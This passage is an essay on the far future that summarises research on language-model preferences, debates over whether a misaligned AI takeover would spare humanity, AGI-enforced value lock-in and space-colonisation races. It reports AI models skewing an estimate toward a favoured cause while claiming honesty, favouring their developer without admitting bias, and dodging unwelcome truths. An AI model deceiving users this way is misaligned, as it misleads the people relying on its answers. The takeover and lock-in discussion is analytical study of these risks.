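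Having more rulers could also help by itself, depending on how much of the universe she needs. Suppose each possible ruler has a 1% chance of using its galaxies in a way she would consider good. With one ruler, she has a 1% chance of a good universe. With a hundred rulers who have equal shares and independent values, she can still expect only 1% of space to go to something good, so on a linear view she gains nothing. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of them builds something good, and if one small region is enough for her, she is much better off with the hundred. Someone whose main fear is that there will be torture anywhere at all has a reason to prefer fewer rulers, because a hundred are also far more likely to include a cruel one.

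## What would AI successors want, and would they feel anything?

We may share the universe with descendants of present AI systems, and we would like to know what they will want. Researchers have begun to measure what present systems prefer, mostly by studying large language models. These models first learn to predict human writing, and then their developers turn them into helpful assistants in a stage called post-training.

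### A kayak or less poverty

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. The list of 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers repeated each question in both orders to estimate how often a model preferred one outcome to the other.

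They then looked for a single set of scores that would explain all of a model's choices. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for wavering. The chance that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better such scores predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

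More capable models had more coherent preferences. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. A model that tossed a coin for every pair would have a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had cycles in under 1%. When they answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

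The models' preferences were less reassuring. The researchers inferred from the choices of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. But larger models generally had stronger preferences against gaining power by force.

Models also became more alike as they became more capable, perhaps because they learn from much the same text. If a hundred AI systems with nearly the same values divided the galaxies among themselves, the result would be little different from one system ruling every galaxy.

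The researchers inferred the exchange rates between lives from fitted curves rather than from direct answers. They assumed that the utility of N lives is a × ln(N) + b, which fitted the choices well. On such a curve, going from ten lives to 10²² adds only 21 times as much utility as going from one life to ten. Taken literally, the curve implies that GPT-4o would gain little from distant galaxies. But answers to hypothetical questions about people are poor evidence of what a model would do with galaxies.

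### Whether the preferences lead to action

People often say they want one thing and then do another, and models might too. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) had eight models play a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and got that many points. Picking 3 also brought something a model might dislike, such as deletion or shutdown, at a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 brought free time. A model that cared about both points and deletion should pick 3 when the threat is mild and give up the extra point when it is severe. Of the 48 pairings of a model with a threat or reward, only 5 showed a coherent trade-off and 26 showed none at all. This doesn't prove that the models had no preferences, because the points were worthless and the models might reasonably have doubted that the threats were real.

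Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models produce better work when promised an outcome they rank highly. They first worked out how seven models ranked outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices that weren't used to build them. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and other pieces for a competition. The prompt promised that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the piece with the high-ranked reward 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. When the prompt just urged the model to do its best, the judges preferred the result 77% of the time.

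So these models had consistent opinions about the world that didn't make them try harder. But in the same experiment, models wrote worse pieces when winning would fund something harmful. Those pieces beat the ordinary ones only 40.5% of the time. The researchers had chosen causes that post-training had probably taught the models to oppose. Perhaps training gives a model a few values that affect its work and many opinions that don't.

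A model's values can also affect its work without the user knowing. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all the world's giraffes. The user added that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and moved down through 48 and 41 million to a final answer of 36 million, while repeatedly stating that this was its honest best estimate. Most of the models tested showed some bias of this kind, though some disclosed it in their reasoning.

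Asking models what they value therefore isn't enough. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used models' medical decisions to infer how they weighed missed diagnoses against false alarms. All the models struggled to describe the weights that best explained their own decisions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences from questionnaire-style tasks didn't carry over directly to games of strategy.

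### A dislike of dull work

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models work on whatever they chose. The models mostly wrote contemplative essays on subjects such as memory and silence, and nearly all of them also preferred questions that led to the kind of work they had chosen. When offered a task or the same task at twice the length, models picked the shorter version more often if the work was dull, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models showed this pattern more strongly.

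They avoided some questions that an honest assistant ought to answer. When the truth was likely to be unwelcome to the person asking, they chose an otherwise similar question instead about six times in seven.

Wang and colleagues think many of these preferences are accidents of training, since no company profits from a model that dislikes alphabetical order. That is plausible, but they couldn't test models before post-training, so they don't know when in training the preferences appeared. A model might, for example, learn to complain about dull work during pretraining, because people often do so in print.

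The result bears on Yudkowsky's example of a mind that has every human value except boredom. These models seem to have acquired something that resembles boredom in at least one respect, though nobody deliberately gave it to them. But the experiment shows only that they choose less of a dull task. Boredom protects the future only if a mind that has found its favourite experience would still want a different one, and nobody has tested that.

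### How close to human, and how fixed

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on ten scales, for values such as tradition, power and self-direction. Most models were further from the nearest country than the two most different countries were from each other. Of 21 representative models, 11 also gave less varied answers than the population of any country.

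The second finding is less striking than it sounds, because one person's answers would also vary less than a whole country's. The first does suggest that models aren't simply average humans, but unusual survey answers don't necessarily mean a less valuable future. Someone who likes novelty more than anyone else in the survey might build a wonderful future, and someone with average answers might build a dreadful one if he had one bad idea about what to do with the galaxies.

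A model's values also depend heavily on its last few months of training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, repeatedly asked models about topics such as immigration during post-training. The first stage, in which a model imitates example answers, largely determined its views. One set of examples made a small model's answers on immigration much more neutral within the first tenth of this stage, while another made the same model more favourable to immigration. The next stage, in which models learn from people's choices between two answers, usually changed little, because the two answers tended to express similar values.

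In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers typical of two opposed groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in proportions from 0 to 100%. On the questions that the training covered, models that answered directly became more one-sided than their examples. Training them to imitate a balanced set of examples could undo this, but with some other training methods no mixture of opinions would restore the balance. Smaller models that learned from these models also picked up their leanings, even when the training included no questions about opinions. If AI systems train their own successors, a bias could spread this way without anybody intending it.

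Developers can also deliberately change a model's values through training. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But training on a narrow task can affect behavior well beyond that task. For example, models that learn to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that this happens late in training, after a model has mastered the coding task, and that stopping earlier avoids it.

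Developers are thus already choosing values, and some publish the values they are aiming for. Anthropic has written a constitution for Claude, which Betley and colleagues note covers how Claude should pursue moral values and relate to the company. They found that Claude rated the AI bubble as less likely to burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic rather than OpenAI. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that its estimate was biased. OpenAI's models showed no similar bias toward OpenAI. Tests like this one are needed to find out what a model values, because a constitution is evidence only of what the company wants it to value.

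### Understanding values and caring about them

Early writers on AI worried that nobody could write down human values for a machine. In 2023 Barnett argued that language models had largely solved this part of the problem. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could judge whether an outcome was good about as well as a fairly thoughtful person. Developers could use such judgements to train other systems, where they would once have had to use a crude measure such as a count of smiling faces.

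According to one summary of his argument, if someone in 2000 had discovered a hundred-line program that perfectly specified human values, everyone would have concluded that those values were simpler than they had thought, and that a machine could aim at whatever the program rated highly. GPT-4 was a much larger and less perfect version of that program, but it existed and anyone could use it.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had never doubted that a powerful AI would understand us. Even with the hundred-line program, developers would still have to make an AI want what the program rated highly, rather than something else that happened to score well in training. One of them added that GPT-4 is about a thousand times bigger than the human genome. If evolution wrote our basic values into our genes, as Yudkowsky thinks, they should easily fit into a model of that size.

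The experiments support both sides. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) found that models instructed to hold particular values reproduced the human pattern of which values tend to go together. That takes knowledge of human values, but it doesn't show which values the models have without such instructions. The knowledge also has gaps. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what a person would pay for various things. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should be willing to pay $10 to swap the second for the first, but the models' estimates weren't consistent in this way.

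Claude's reasoning about giraffes shows that an AI can understand honesty without caring enough about it to be honest. It knew what an honest estimate was, said so several times, and gave a different one. Its dishonesty in that case came from another human value, a wish to help a good cause.

Barnett's argument weakens the claim that human values are too complicated to give to a machine. But it leaves open whether training makes a model care about those values or only about producing answers people approve of. A powerful optimiser might also seek out the model's mistakes, as with the learned faces.

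### A trillionth part for humanity

An AI that wanted something worthless might still care about people a little, as people care a little about cows. In the discussion of Soares's essay on cosmopolitan values, Christiano argued that this is quite likely. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, but he objected to Soares and Yudkowsky's near certainty that everyone would die.

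Very little kindness would be enough to save us. The Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that controlled only the solar system could let the Earth keep all its sunlight by giving people a billionth of the Sun's energy. A trillionth would be less than 1% of the sunlight the Earth gets now, but still about twenty times as much power as humanity uses. Christiano accepted that an AI with so little kindness might kill people and store records of their brains to run later. Once the AI had settled all 10²² reachable stars, a trillionth of them would be ten billion, more than one for every person now alive.

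Soares replied that there are many ways to care about weaker creatures, and most would go badly for us. An AI might grant everyone's wishes exactly as stated, and only the most careful people would survive. If it wanted to satisfy a baby, it would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. It might also find something slightly better to do with the same resources. Soares said he might pay five dollars to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same money could help them develop until they understood friendship.

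Christiano thought this made kindness sound much harder than it is. If people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated it, most people would stop and try something else. People can notice that somebody doesn't want to be killed even if they have no theory of ideal preferences.

They also disagreed about how surprising human kindness is. Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents of our history that made us kind, such as the need to trade favours, and concluded that machines would almost certainly lack kindness. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion, because if kindness is the sum of ten independent influences of similar size, it should vary less between kinds of mind, relative to its average, than if it depended on only one. With ten equal influences, the relative spread is about a third of what it is with one. AI systems also have influences that favour kindness, since they learn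 to imitate people and train in settings that reward being kind to humans.

This is a good argument against near certainty, but it assumes that a comparable set of influences shapes machines. Christiano agreed that a related point had some force: evolution shaped us while we were too stupid to see when kindness didn't benefit us, whereas developers keep training AI as it gets smarter. He thought this would matter only if kindness were a disadvantage in training.

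Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that concern for existing creatures would survive much reflection. An AI that liked human-like beings might prefer to make better ones. Another reader asked why an AI that was one-trillionth kind wouldn't also be one-trillionth spiteful. Our treatment of cows is also discouraging, because we spend far more on eating them than on giving them what they want.

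By the end, Soares had changed his view slightly, and thought there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI with the wrong goals would change people to suit itself instead of killing them.

Even if Christiano is right, the rest of the universe could be worthless. On a linear view, a future in which people make perfect use of a trillionth of the stars, and the AI makes paperclips from the rest, is worth 10⁻¹² of a best feasible future. Someone who thinks a few billion flourishing lives are close to the most value possible would consider the same future very good. Whether Christiano is right matters enormously to people alive now, whatever they think about distant galaxies.

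### Whether there would be anyone inside

Soares expects that an AI with the wrong goals would probably leave the universe without conscious experience. To show that powerful optimisation doesn't require consciousness, he uses the example of a time machine that resets the world until a chosen outcome occurs. It could bring about extremely unlikely events without thinking or feeling anything.

The example shows that an optimiser could lack experience, but not that a real AI would. A real AI can't reset the world, so it has to predict, remember and plan with limited computing power, as brains do, and this kind of work might be what makes brains conscious.

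Barnett thinks consciousness evolved more than once and tends to come with complex minds. If so, very capable AI will probably be conscious. But his evidence comes entirely from animals, which all have nerve cells and bodies to maintain. Insects, birds and bats evolved powered flight separately, and all of them flap their wings, but aeroplanes fly without flapping. AI might similarly become very capable without being conscious. Pearce holds the minority view that digital computers can't be conscious at all.

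Scientists haven't settled whether AI systems could feel anything. Mikaelson and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Long and others, which argued that some AI systems may be conscious in the near future and that their welfare deserves serious attention now. Researchers who want evidence from behaviour often look for trade-offs, because they think weighing very different goods against each other takes conscious thought. In an earlier version of the points game, Keeling and others threatened models with pain or offered them pleasure. Most models did more to avoid pain than to get pleasure. Claude 3.5 gave up points to avoid pain but not to gain pleasure, while GPT-4o gave them up more readily for pleasure.

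None of this shows that the models felt anything. A model trained on millions of descriptions of pain would have learned that people avoid it, and some models seemed to treat "extremely mild" pain as severe, perhaps because of the word "extremely". The incoherent choices about deletion that Mikaelson and colleagues found in their own game aren't evidence against feeling either, since a mouse can be in pain without having consistent views about its own death. In a survey that ran from 2021 to 2023, a fifth of Americans thought some AI systems were already sentient, so people may decide how to treat these systems long before anyone understands them.

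If powerful AI systems feel nothing, a hedonist would value a universe containing only them and their products no more than one full of paperclips. Someone who thinks a life goes well when its desires are satisfied might value it more, if they count desires that involve no feeling.

If the systems feel, the future's value depends on how many of them there are and whether their lives are pleasant. Suppose AIs use 1% of all resources to run their own minds and turn the rest into paperclips. If those minds are happy, but only a tenth as efficient at producing happiness as the best possible minds, a hedonist who values happiness linearly would value the universe at 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, on a scale where a best feasible future is worth 1. If there is an even chance that the AIs feel nothing, the expected value falls to 0.0005. If their lives are as bad as the happy lives would have been good, the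 universe is worth −0.001.

She would gain more from a small change in what the AIs want. If they spent 1% of the universe on the best possible lives for others, that would add 0.01, ten times the value of their own happiness. But if minds like theirs filled the whole universe, their happiness would be worth 0.1, ten times the value of that change, so it would matter a great deal whether they had any.

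## Can any set of values last, and which would competition favour?

The values of the first successors will shape distant galaxies only if their descendants still hold those values when they arrive. The journey could take billions of years, and no human society has kept its values unchanged for even a few thousand. Many people therefore expect any influence we have on future values to disappear over time. They do expect preventing extinction to have a lasting effect, because extinction is permanent.

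MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that extinction is less of an exception than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives aliens about a 50% chance of settling our part of space. If we also put the chance of another species building a civilisation at 50%, our region would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. Preventing human extinction would then be only a quarter as valuable as it seems, assuming the replacements would do as much good as we would. Anyone who thinks it is more valuable than that must expect human values to last and to do more good than the replacements' values.

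Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes lock-in as an event that makes some distribution of power, values or institutions effectively permanent. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, uses a broader definition, in which a feature of society is locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. On this definition, a society's values could keep changing after lock-in, as long as only a few long-run outcomes were possible.

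The fact that values have changed constantly so far is only weak evidence that they always will. They could still settle, as a roulette ball does after bouncing around unpredictably. MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

### How a goal could outlast the people who set it

Rulers have never been able to control the distant future, because they die, their heirs disagree with them, and the institutions they leave behind drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can, would remove these limits. MacAskill retells their argument with a government that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last for ever:

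1. The government trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to want it enforced.
2. It puts this AGI in charge of the country, or builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. It regularly restarts an original copy to check that the working systems, which go on learning, still have the goals they started with.

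MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

Keeping the stored copies accurate is the easy part. Suppose three computers each hold the text of the constitution, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting a given letter before the next check. If the computers correct one another by majority vote, an error survives only when at least two corrupt the same letter, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. This assumes the errors are independent, so the computers should be far apart. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent agents could then disrupt such an institution.

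Keeping a goal stable is harder in a mind that learns. If an AGI looked up its goals in a separate file, its makers could protect the file and let everything else change. Current language models have no such file, and further training can shift their values considerably. The plan therefore relies on the original copy to check whether its more experienced descendants still hold its values. After a thousand years, the original might not understand the technology involved, or a cleverer system might fool it. Nobody has shown that an old AI could reliably recognise its own values in a far more capable one.

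Rulers might also stay in power themselves. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely. Ageless copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. A ruler who was willing to die could instead design the next generation to agree with him. He would need no secret police, because his subjects would sincerely support him.

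Values could also become fixed without a dictator. If people learn to edit their own minds, a religious believer might make his faith immune to future evidence, and a party member might make her loyalty irrevocable. In some communities, anyone who refused to do the same might come under suspicion.

The remaining threat comes from outside. Conquerors have often replaced the values of the conquered, but *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes MacAskill as saying that a single globally dominant value system would face no such conflict. Several powers could also keep their values if each could defend itself, or if they signed a treaty and built their military AI systems to enforce it. The treaty would require them to understand one another's systems well enough to know that the systems would obey. New inventions have also destabilised many governments, but that would stop once scientists had discovered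 nearly everything there was to discover.

### From ten years to for ever

A government could lock in its power even if it can't do so at first. MacAskill describes leaders who can be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years. They use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks someone may already be able to reach it.

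Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. The table compares three governments that each have a 10% risk of losing power in their first decade.

| Risk in later decades | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10 million years | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 10% divided by the number of the decade (5% in the second, 3.3% in the third) | 59% | 24% | 0 |
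| Halves every decade | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The government in the middle row is certain to fall eventually, even though its risk keeps shrinking towards zero. A government has any chance of lasting for ever only if its risks, added up over all time, come to a finite total. The risks that rulers know about might well fall that fast, but a danger nobody has thought of doesn't halve every ten years just because the rulers get better at handling the others.

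### Early control of the stars

The settlement of space could be an unusually important moment in history, because whoever owns a star system might be able to hold it against any attacker. MacAskill thinks this is more likely than not, though he isn't confident. An attacker would have to cross many light years, and the defender would probably see it coming. The attacker's information would be years out of date, so the defender could move the targets around at random. The defender could also surround the system with dust, because a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light would set off something like a nuclear explosion when it hit a grain. As a last resort, the defender could threaten to destroy whatever the attacker hoped to capture.

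If all this is right, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. If groups could keep whatever stars they claimed first, the stars would go to whichever groups were powerful when settlement began, while an auction would give them to whoever was rich then. The owners might later trade or give away some, but the result would still depend heavily on the initial division. Settlement could begin soon after the arrival of very capable AI. MacAskill estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and every other galaxy within reach.

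Others think space would be much less secure. An article in the magazine Nautilus draws on evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that colonising the universe could make humanity's annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* rejects a similar argument by Phil Torres, calling his Hobbesian picture of space largely flawed. The two sides may be thinking of different dangers. A star system could be very hard to capture but fairly easy to wreck. Agents who wanted resources would then have little reason to attack, but agents who feared or hated one another still might.

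### The race to the frontier

So far, these arguments have assumed that whoever holds the resources can use them as they like. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, examined what would happen if nobody could enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, so that each went to whoever reached it first. In his model, colonists land at a star, build up an economy and launch "seeds" towards other stars. Many seeds fail on the way. The number of new colonies that each colony founds is

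G = N/A

where N is the number of seeds it launches, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive. If a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives, G is 10. Those colonists can afford to take more risks. They could launch sooner with fewer seeds, or send them faster and lose more of them, and still leave descendants ahead of everyone else. Sooner or later somebody does, and those descendants become the new frontier. This continues until G falls to 1 at the very front, where on average only one seed from each colony survives to found another.

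After enough rounds of colonisation, everyone near the frontier descends from the fastest colonists and behaves as they did. According to Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), they would spend almost nothing on luxuries and use up each star's most accessible resources as fast as they could, without caring what happens there after they leave. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

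Hanson thinks these colonists could still find happiness and nobility in their hard lives. They might, but selection would preserve their happiness only if it didn't slow them down. The same is true of digital workers. An employer who can copy minds will copy whichever mind does the most work per joule. If a love of music uses energy and adds nothing to the work, minds without it will do more work per joule, and the economy could fill with efficient workers who enjoy nothing. But if pleasure is part of what makes a mind learn and persevere, as it seems to be in animals, it would survive. Nobody knows which of these is true of artificial minds.

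Competition between states raises a similar worry about how people will be treated. Governments have had practical reasons to look after citizens who work, pay taxes and fight. MacAskill warns that even democracies could well become autocratic once human labour has no economic or military use.

Selection can also favour expansion when nobody is racing. Most of the people who go to distant galaxies will be those who want them, so their values will be overrepresented there, however common other values are at home.

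### How many generations selection gets

Selection takes many generations to have much effect, and Hanson's model has many because it assumes that seeds travel in short hops. Suppose one type of colonist founds 0.1% more colonies per generation than another. If each hop is ten light years, crossing the Milky Way takes about 10,000 generations, and the ratio of the first type to the second grows about 22,000-fold. Over two generations, the ratio grows by only 0.2%.

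Two generations of probes may be enough to reach every star in every reachable galaxy. *[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization* summarises a proposal in which one solar system sends a probe directly to each galaxy, and each probe then builds more probes and sends them to every star there. The post suggests that another method would be more efficient. *Space races* makes the same contrast and says that long launches leave evolution few chances to act, though competition within a civilisation might still change its strategy. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly travel a million light years in one voyage. Much of this disagreement about values therefore comes from different engineering assumptions about how far and how fast a probe can travel in one voyage.

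The scope for selection also depends on whether people coordinate before the race begins. According to Hanson, a strong and stable central government could in principle make all colonists behave alike for a million years. While the economy near Earth is still growing quickly, the government can send faster ships to overtake anyone who leaves without permission. Hanson expects it to lose control of frontier behaviour permanently once growth slows and enough varied colonists are far enough away.

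But the frontier will eventually be a small part of the settled universe, and Hanson reaches quite different conclusions about the regions behind it. He expects that a few colonists will stay at some stars after the seeds have left, and that they could hold those stars against newcomers indefinitely. So on his account, although the race decides who settles a region, what happens there afterwards will depend for a long time on whatever these colonists happen to want. Selection works weakly against staying behind at all, so it doesn't determine what those who stay will want, and he calls their strategies "somewhat arbitrary".

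### Saving 99% and saving 90%

The pressure towards thrift can be strong even without a race for stars. Suppose that two groups start out equally rich, and that each group's output is proportional to its wealth. The savers reinvest 99% of their output, while the spenders reinvest 90% and use the rest for things they enjoy. Their growth rates are in the ratio 99 to 90, or 11 to 10, so the savers' wealth doubles eleven times while the spenders' doubles ten times. After the savers' wealth has doubled n times,

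savers' wealth ÷ spenders' wealth = 2^(n/11)

| Times the savers' wealth has doubled | Savers' wealth relative to spenders' | Spenders' share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 11 | 2 | 33% |
| 44 | 16 | 6% |
| 117 | about 1,600 | 0.06% |

Growing from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's entire output takes about 44 doublings, and growing from one star to 10²² stars takes about 73 more. Hanson estimates that the economy now doubles every fifteen years, so the first 44 doublings would take 660 years. He also thinks the economy might somehow begin to double every two weeks within this century, and at that rate they would take less than two years.

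The spenders don't get poorer. Their final share would still be about twelve million of the twenty billion reachable galaxies, though on a linear view they would have lost nearly everything.

The last row is exaggerated, because a civilisation spreading through space can't keep doubling at a steady rate. Once it has filled a sphere a billion light years in radius, it needs about another 260 million years to double its volume, even if it expands at close to the speed of light. At that stage, travelling faster helps more than saving more. The example also assumes that the spenders never notice what is happening to them.

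### Expanding first and enjoying later

Shulman has argued that the spenders should notice and change their plans. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that set out to settle the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians need not lose everything to the Locusts, because they can expand almost as fast until they reach the most distant galaxies they can get to, and only then start to build the societies they want.

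In the growth example, patience means giving up little because most of the wealth arrives at the end. By the last row of the table, the spenders' total consumption is worth only about a ninth of what they own. The savers consume 1% of their output, but by then their total consumption is roughly 150 times the spenders'.

Unlike the Locusts' probes, the Eudaimonians' would have to carry instructions for creating good lives later. Any probe already needs an AI, star charts and a vast library of technology, so Shulman suggests that the extra instructions might increase the data by one part in a billion. Since most of a probe's mass is engines, fuel and shielding, the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which would matter far less than chance differences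 in the distances between stars.

If the two civilisations split the universe, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had all of it. The Locusts would keep burning resources in their half for ever smaller gains, perhaps dismantling clusters of galaxies to speed up the frontier very slightly for a short time. The Eudaimonians would match them only while the extra speed won more resources than it used up, so they would have no reason to burn the last stars they reached.

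Instructions for rich and happy lives would probably be longer than instructions for hedonium, as one reader objected, but this hardly affects the race. Even if the instructions for a good society were a thousand times longer than in Shulman's example, they would increase the data by only one part in a million. So the race gives hedonists very little advantage over people who want varied societies, and gives paperclip maximisers very little advantage over either.

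Hanson replied that he largely accepted the argument. He agreed that agents who control a large part of the early frontier can control a large part of what is left at the end, if they first compete as hard as everyone else. He added that this takes great foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a person who has it.

### What can't wait until the end

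An agent that wants to keep its goals can postpone enjoyment, but it can't postpone checking that each new design for a successor shares those goals, because it has to do this before it builds the successor. A reckless agent that is happy for any descendant to flourish can skip the checks and try new designs sooner. If the careful agent reinvests only 90% of its output because of the checks, and the reckless one reinvests 99%, the reckless agent outgrows the careful one just as the savers outgrow the spenders, and the careful agent can't catch up by being patient. Similarly, many countries lost control of their colonies, and some of those colonies became more powerful than the countries that founded them.

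Competition might favour agents that care little about what their successors want. That would be bad for anyone who hopes to spread human values through space, but it would also put paperclip maximisers at a disadvantage, because they care very much that their successors still want paperclips. The future would then belong to a changing population of minds, somewhat like an alien species, and might be much more valuable than a future full of paperclips.

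Checking should take less effort once technology stops improving. An agent that will never need a better design can check one design thoroughly and copy it a trillion times, with error correction to keep the copies exact. Hanson's own model assumes that technology has stopped improving much by the time the race is well under way. So values are probably most at risk earlier, while AI systems are still redesigning one another every few months. Any values that survive that period may change little during the race through space.

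Patience also depends on secure property, because the Eudaimonians gain nothing by leaving their stars unused if somebody else can take them. Hanson agrees with MacAskill that a moderately developed colony could defend itself with far fewer resources than a successful invasion would take, but he allows that long-distance weapons might be able to destroy one using few resources. Shulman concedes that the need for defence could spoil very slow plans, such as spreading the use of a star's energy over trillions of years to get more computation from it at lower temperatures. Its owners could still use the energy quickly and get much of the benefit.

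The race must also end. In a universe with unlimited reachable space, even a handicap of one part in a trillion would eventually be decisive. After a trillion trillion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them. In our universe, accelerating expansion puts distant galaxies out of reach, so settlement ends at some last galaxy, and the Eudaimonians then have time to enjoy what they have. Without that limit, we would lose the best reason to think that slower agents can keep up.

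Even when all these conditions hold, the argument shows only that agents with good values can compete. Someone still has to send probes carrying those values. One of Shulman's readers doubted that anyone would, since creating happiness billions of light years away brings the sender no profit. He also worried that the probes themselves might suffer, perhaps feeling something like starvation when they ran out of energy. Shulman replied that probes would be mostly engine and shielding, with little room for computation, so the minds the colonists later created on purpose would matter far more. The reader came to think he had probably been at least somewhat too pessimistic.

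### Whether values ought to last

People who agree that values could last may still disagree about whether they should. Hanson neither praises nor condemns his frontier, and says that whether he would welcome it depends on the realistic alternatives. He expects the inhabitants of any future to find their world as ordinary and morally mixed as we find ours. One of Shulman's readers called it bizarre to try to dictate the values of beings who will live billions of years from now. He thinks our job is to keep the spark alive, because our descendants will know better than we do what they want.

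They will certainly know what they want, but this doesn't show that they will want anything worthwhile. Colonists who cared only about speed would approve of their own values, just as we approve of ours.

Asking how a change in values comes about may help to tell progress from loss. A woman who gives up a prejudice after meeting the people she was prejudiced against will usually be glad of the change, and might have hoped for it beforehand. Her great-grandchildren might lose their sense of humour because humourless workers are cheaper, not because anyone has found anything wrong with humour. She could welcome the first kind of change, however far it went, and resist the second. The distinction isn't always clear in practice, because people often accept arguments when they suit the economy of the time.

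The strongest reason not to make our values permanent now is that some of them are probably wrong. If the rulers of 1700 had made theirs permanent, there would still be slavery. MacAskill mentions a saying associated with the physicist Max Planck, that science advances one funeral at a time, and suspects that moral progress may also depend on new people who grow up without their elders' convictions. If well-meaning parents could choose their children's moral views, they might end that progress.

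People have often tried to fix values by force, sometimes successfully. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 there were no Cathars left in Europe. People who aren't fanatics can also be tempted to lock in their values. MacAskill points out that it can seem reckless not to, because a fascist government might come to power later. But fascists could use the same reasoning to lock in their own values against liberals.

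A rough calculation can compare the two fears. Suppose that fixing our present values would lead to a future worth 0.1, where the best feasible future is worth 1. If we leave values free to change, they might improve and lead to a future worth 0.5, or drift and lead to a future worth 0. Leaving them free is then the better bet if the chance of improvement is above 20%. If there is also a 5% chance of drifting into a future worth −1, as bad as the best one is good, the chance of improvement has to be above 30%. If fixing our present values would instead lead to a future worth 0.4, the chance of improvement would have to be above 80%, even without that 5% risk.

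She might prefer to lock in a way of changing values and leave the values themselves open. The framers of the US Constitution did something like this, and many of their liberal values have lasted more than 250 years in modified form. A viatopia would protect the conditions for debate without deciding the outcome. But somebody has to choose which procedures to protect and who may take part in them. A rule that only humans may vote would exclude most of a society made up mainly of digital minds, and if an AGI enforced it, those minds might have no way to change it.

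MacAskill would therefore make new global arrangements explicitly temporary and delay the settlement of space. He suggests, for example, that countries could agree now to limits that would take effect once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. An expiry date gives later generations a chance to correct mistakes, unless the people in power have by then made sure they will keep it.
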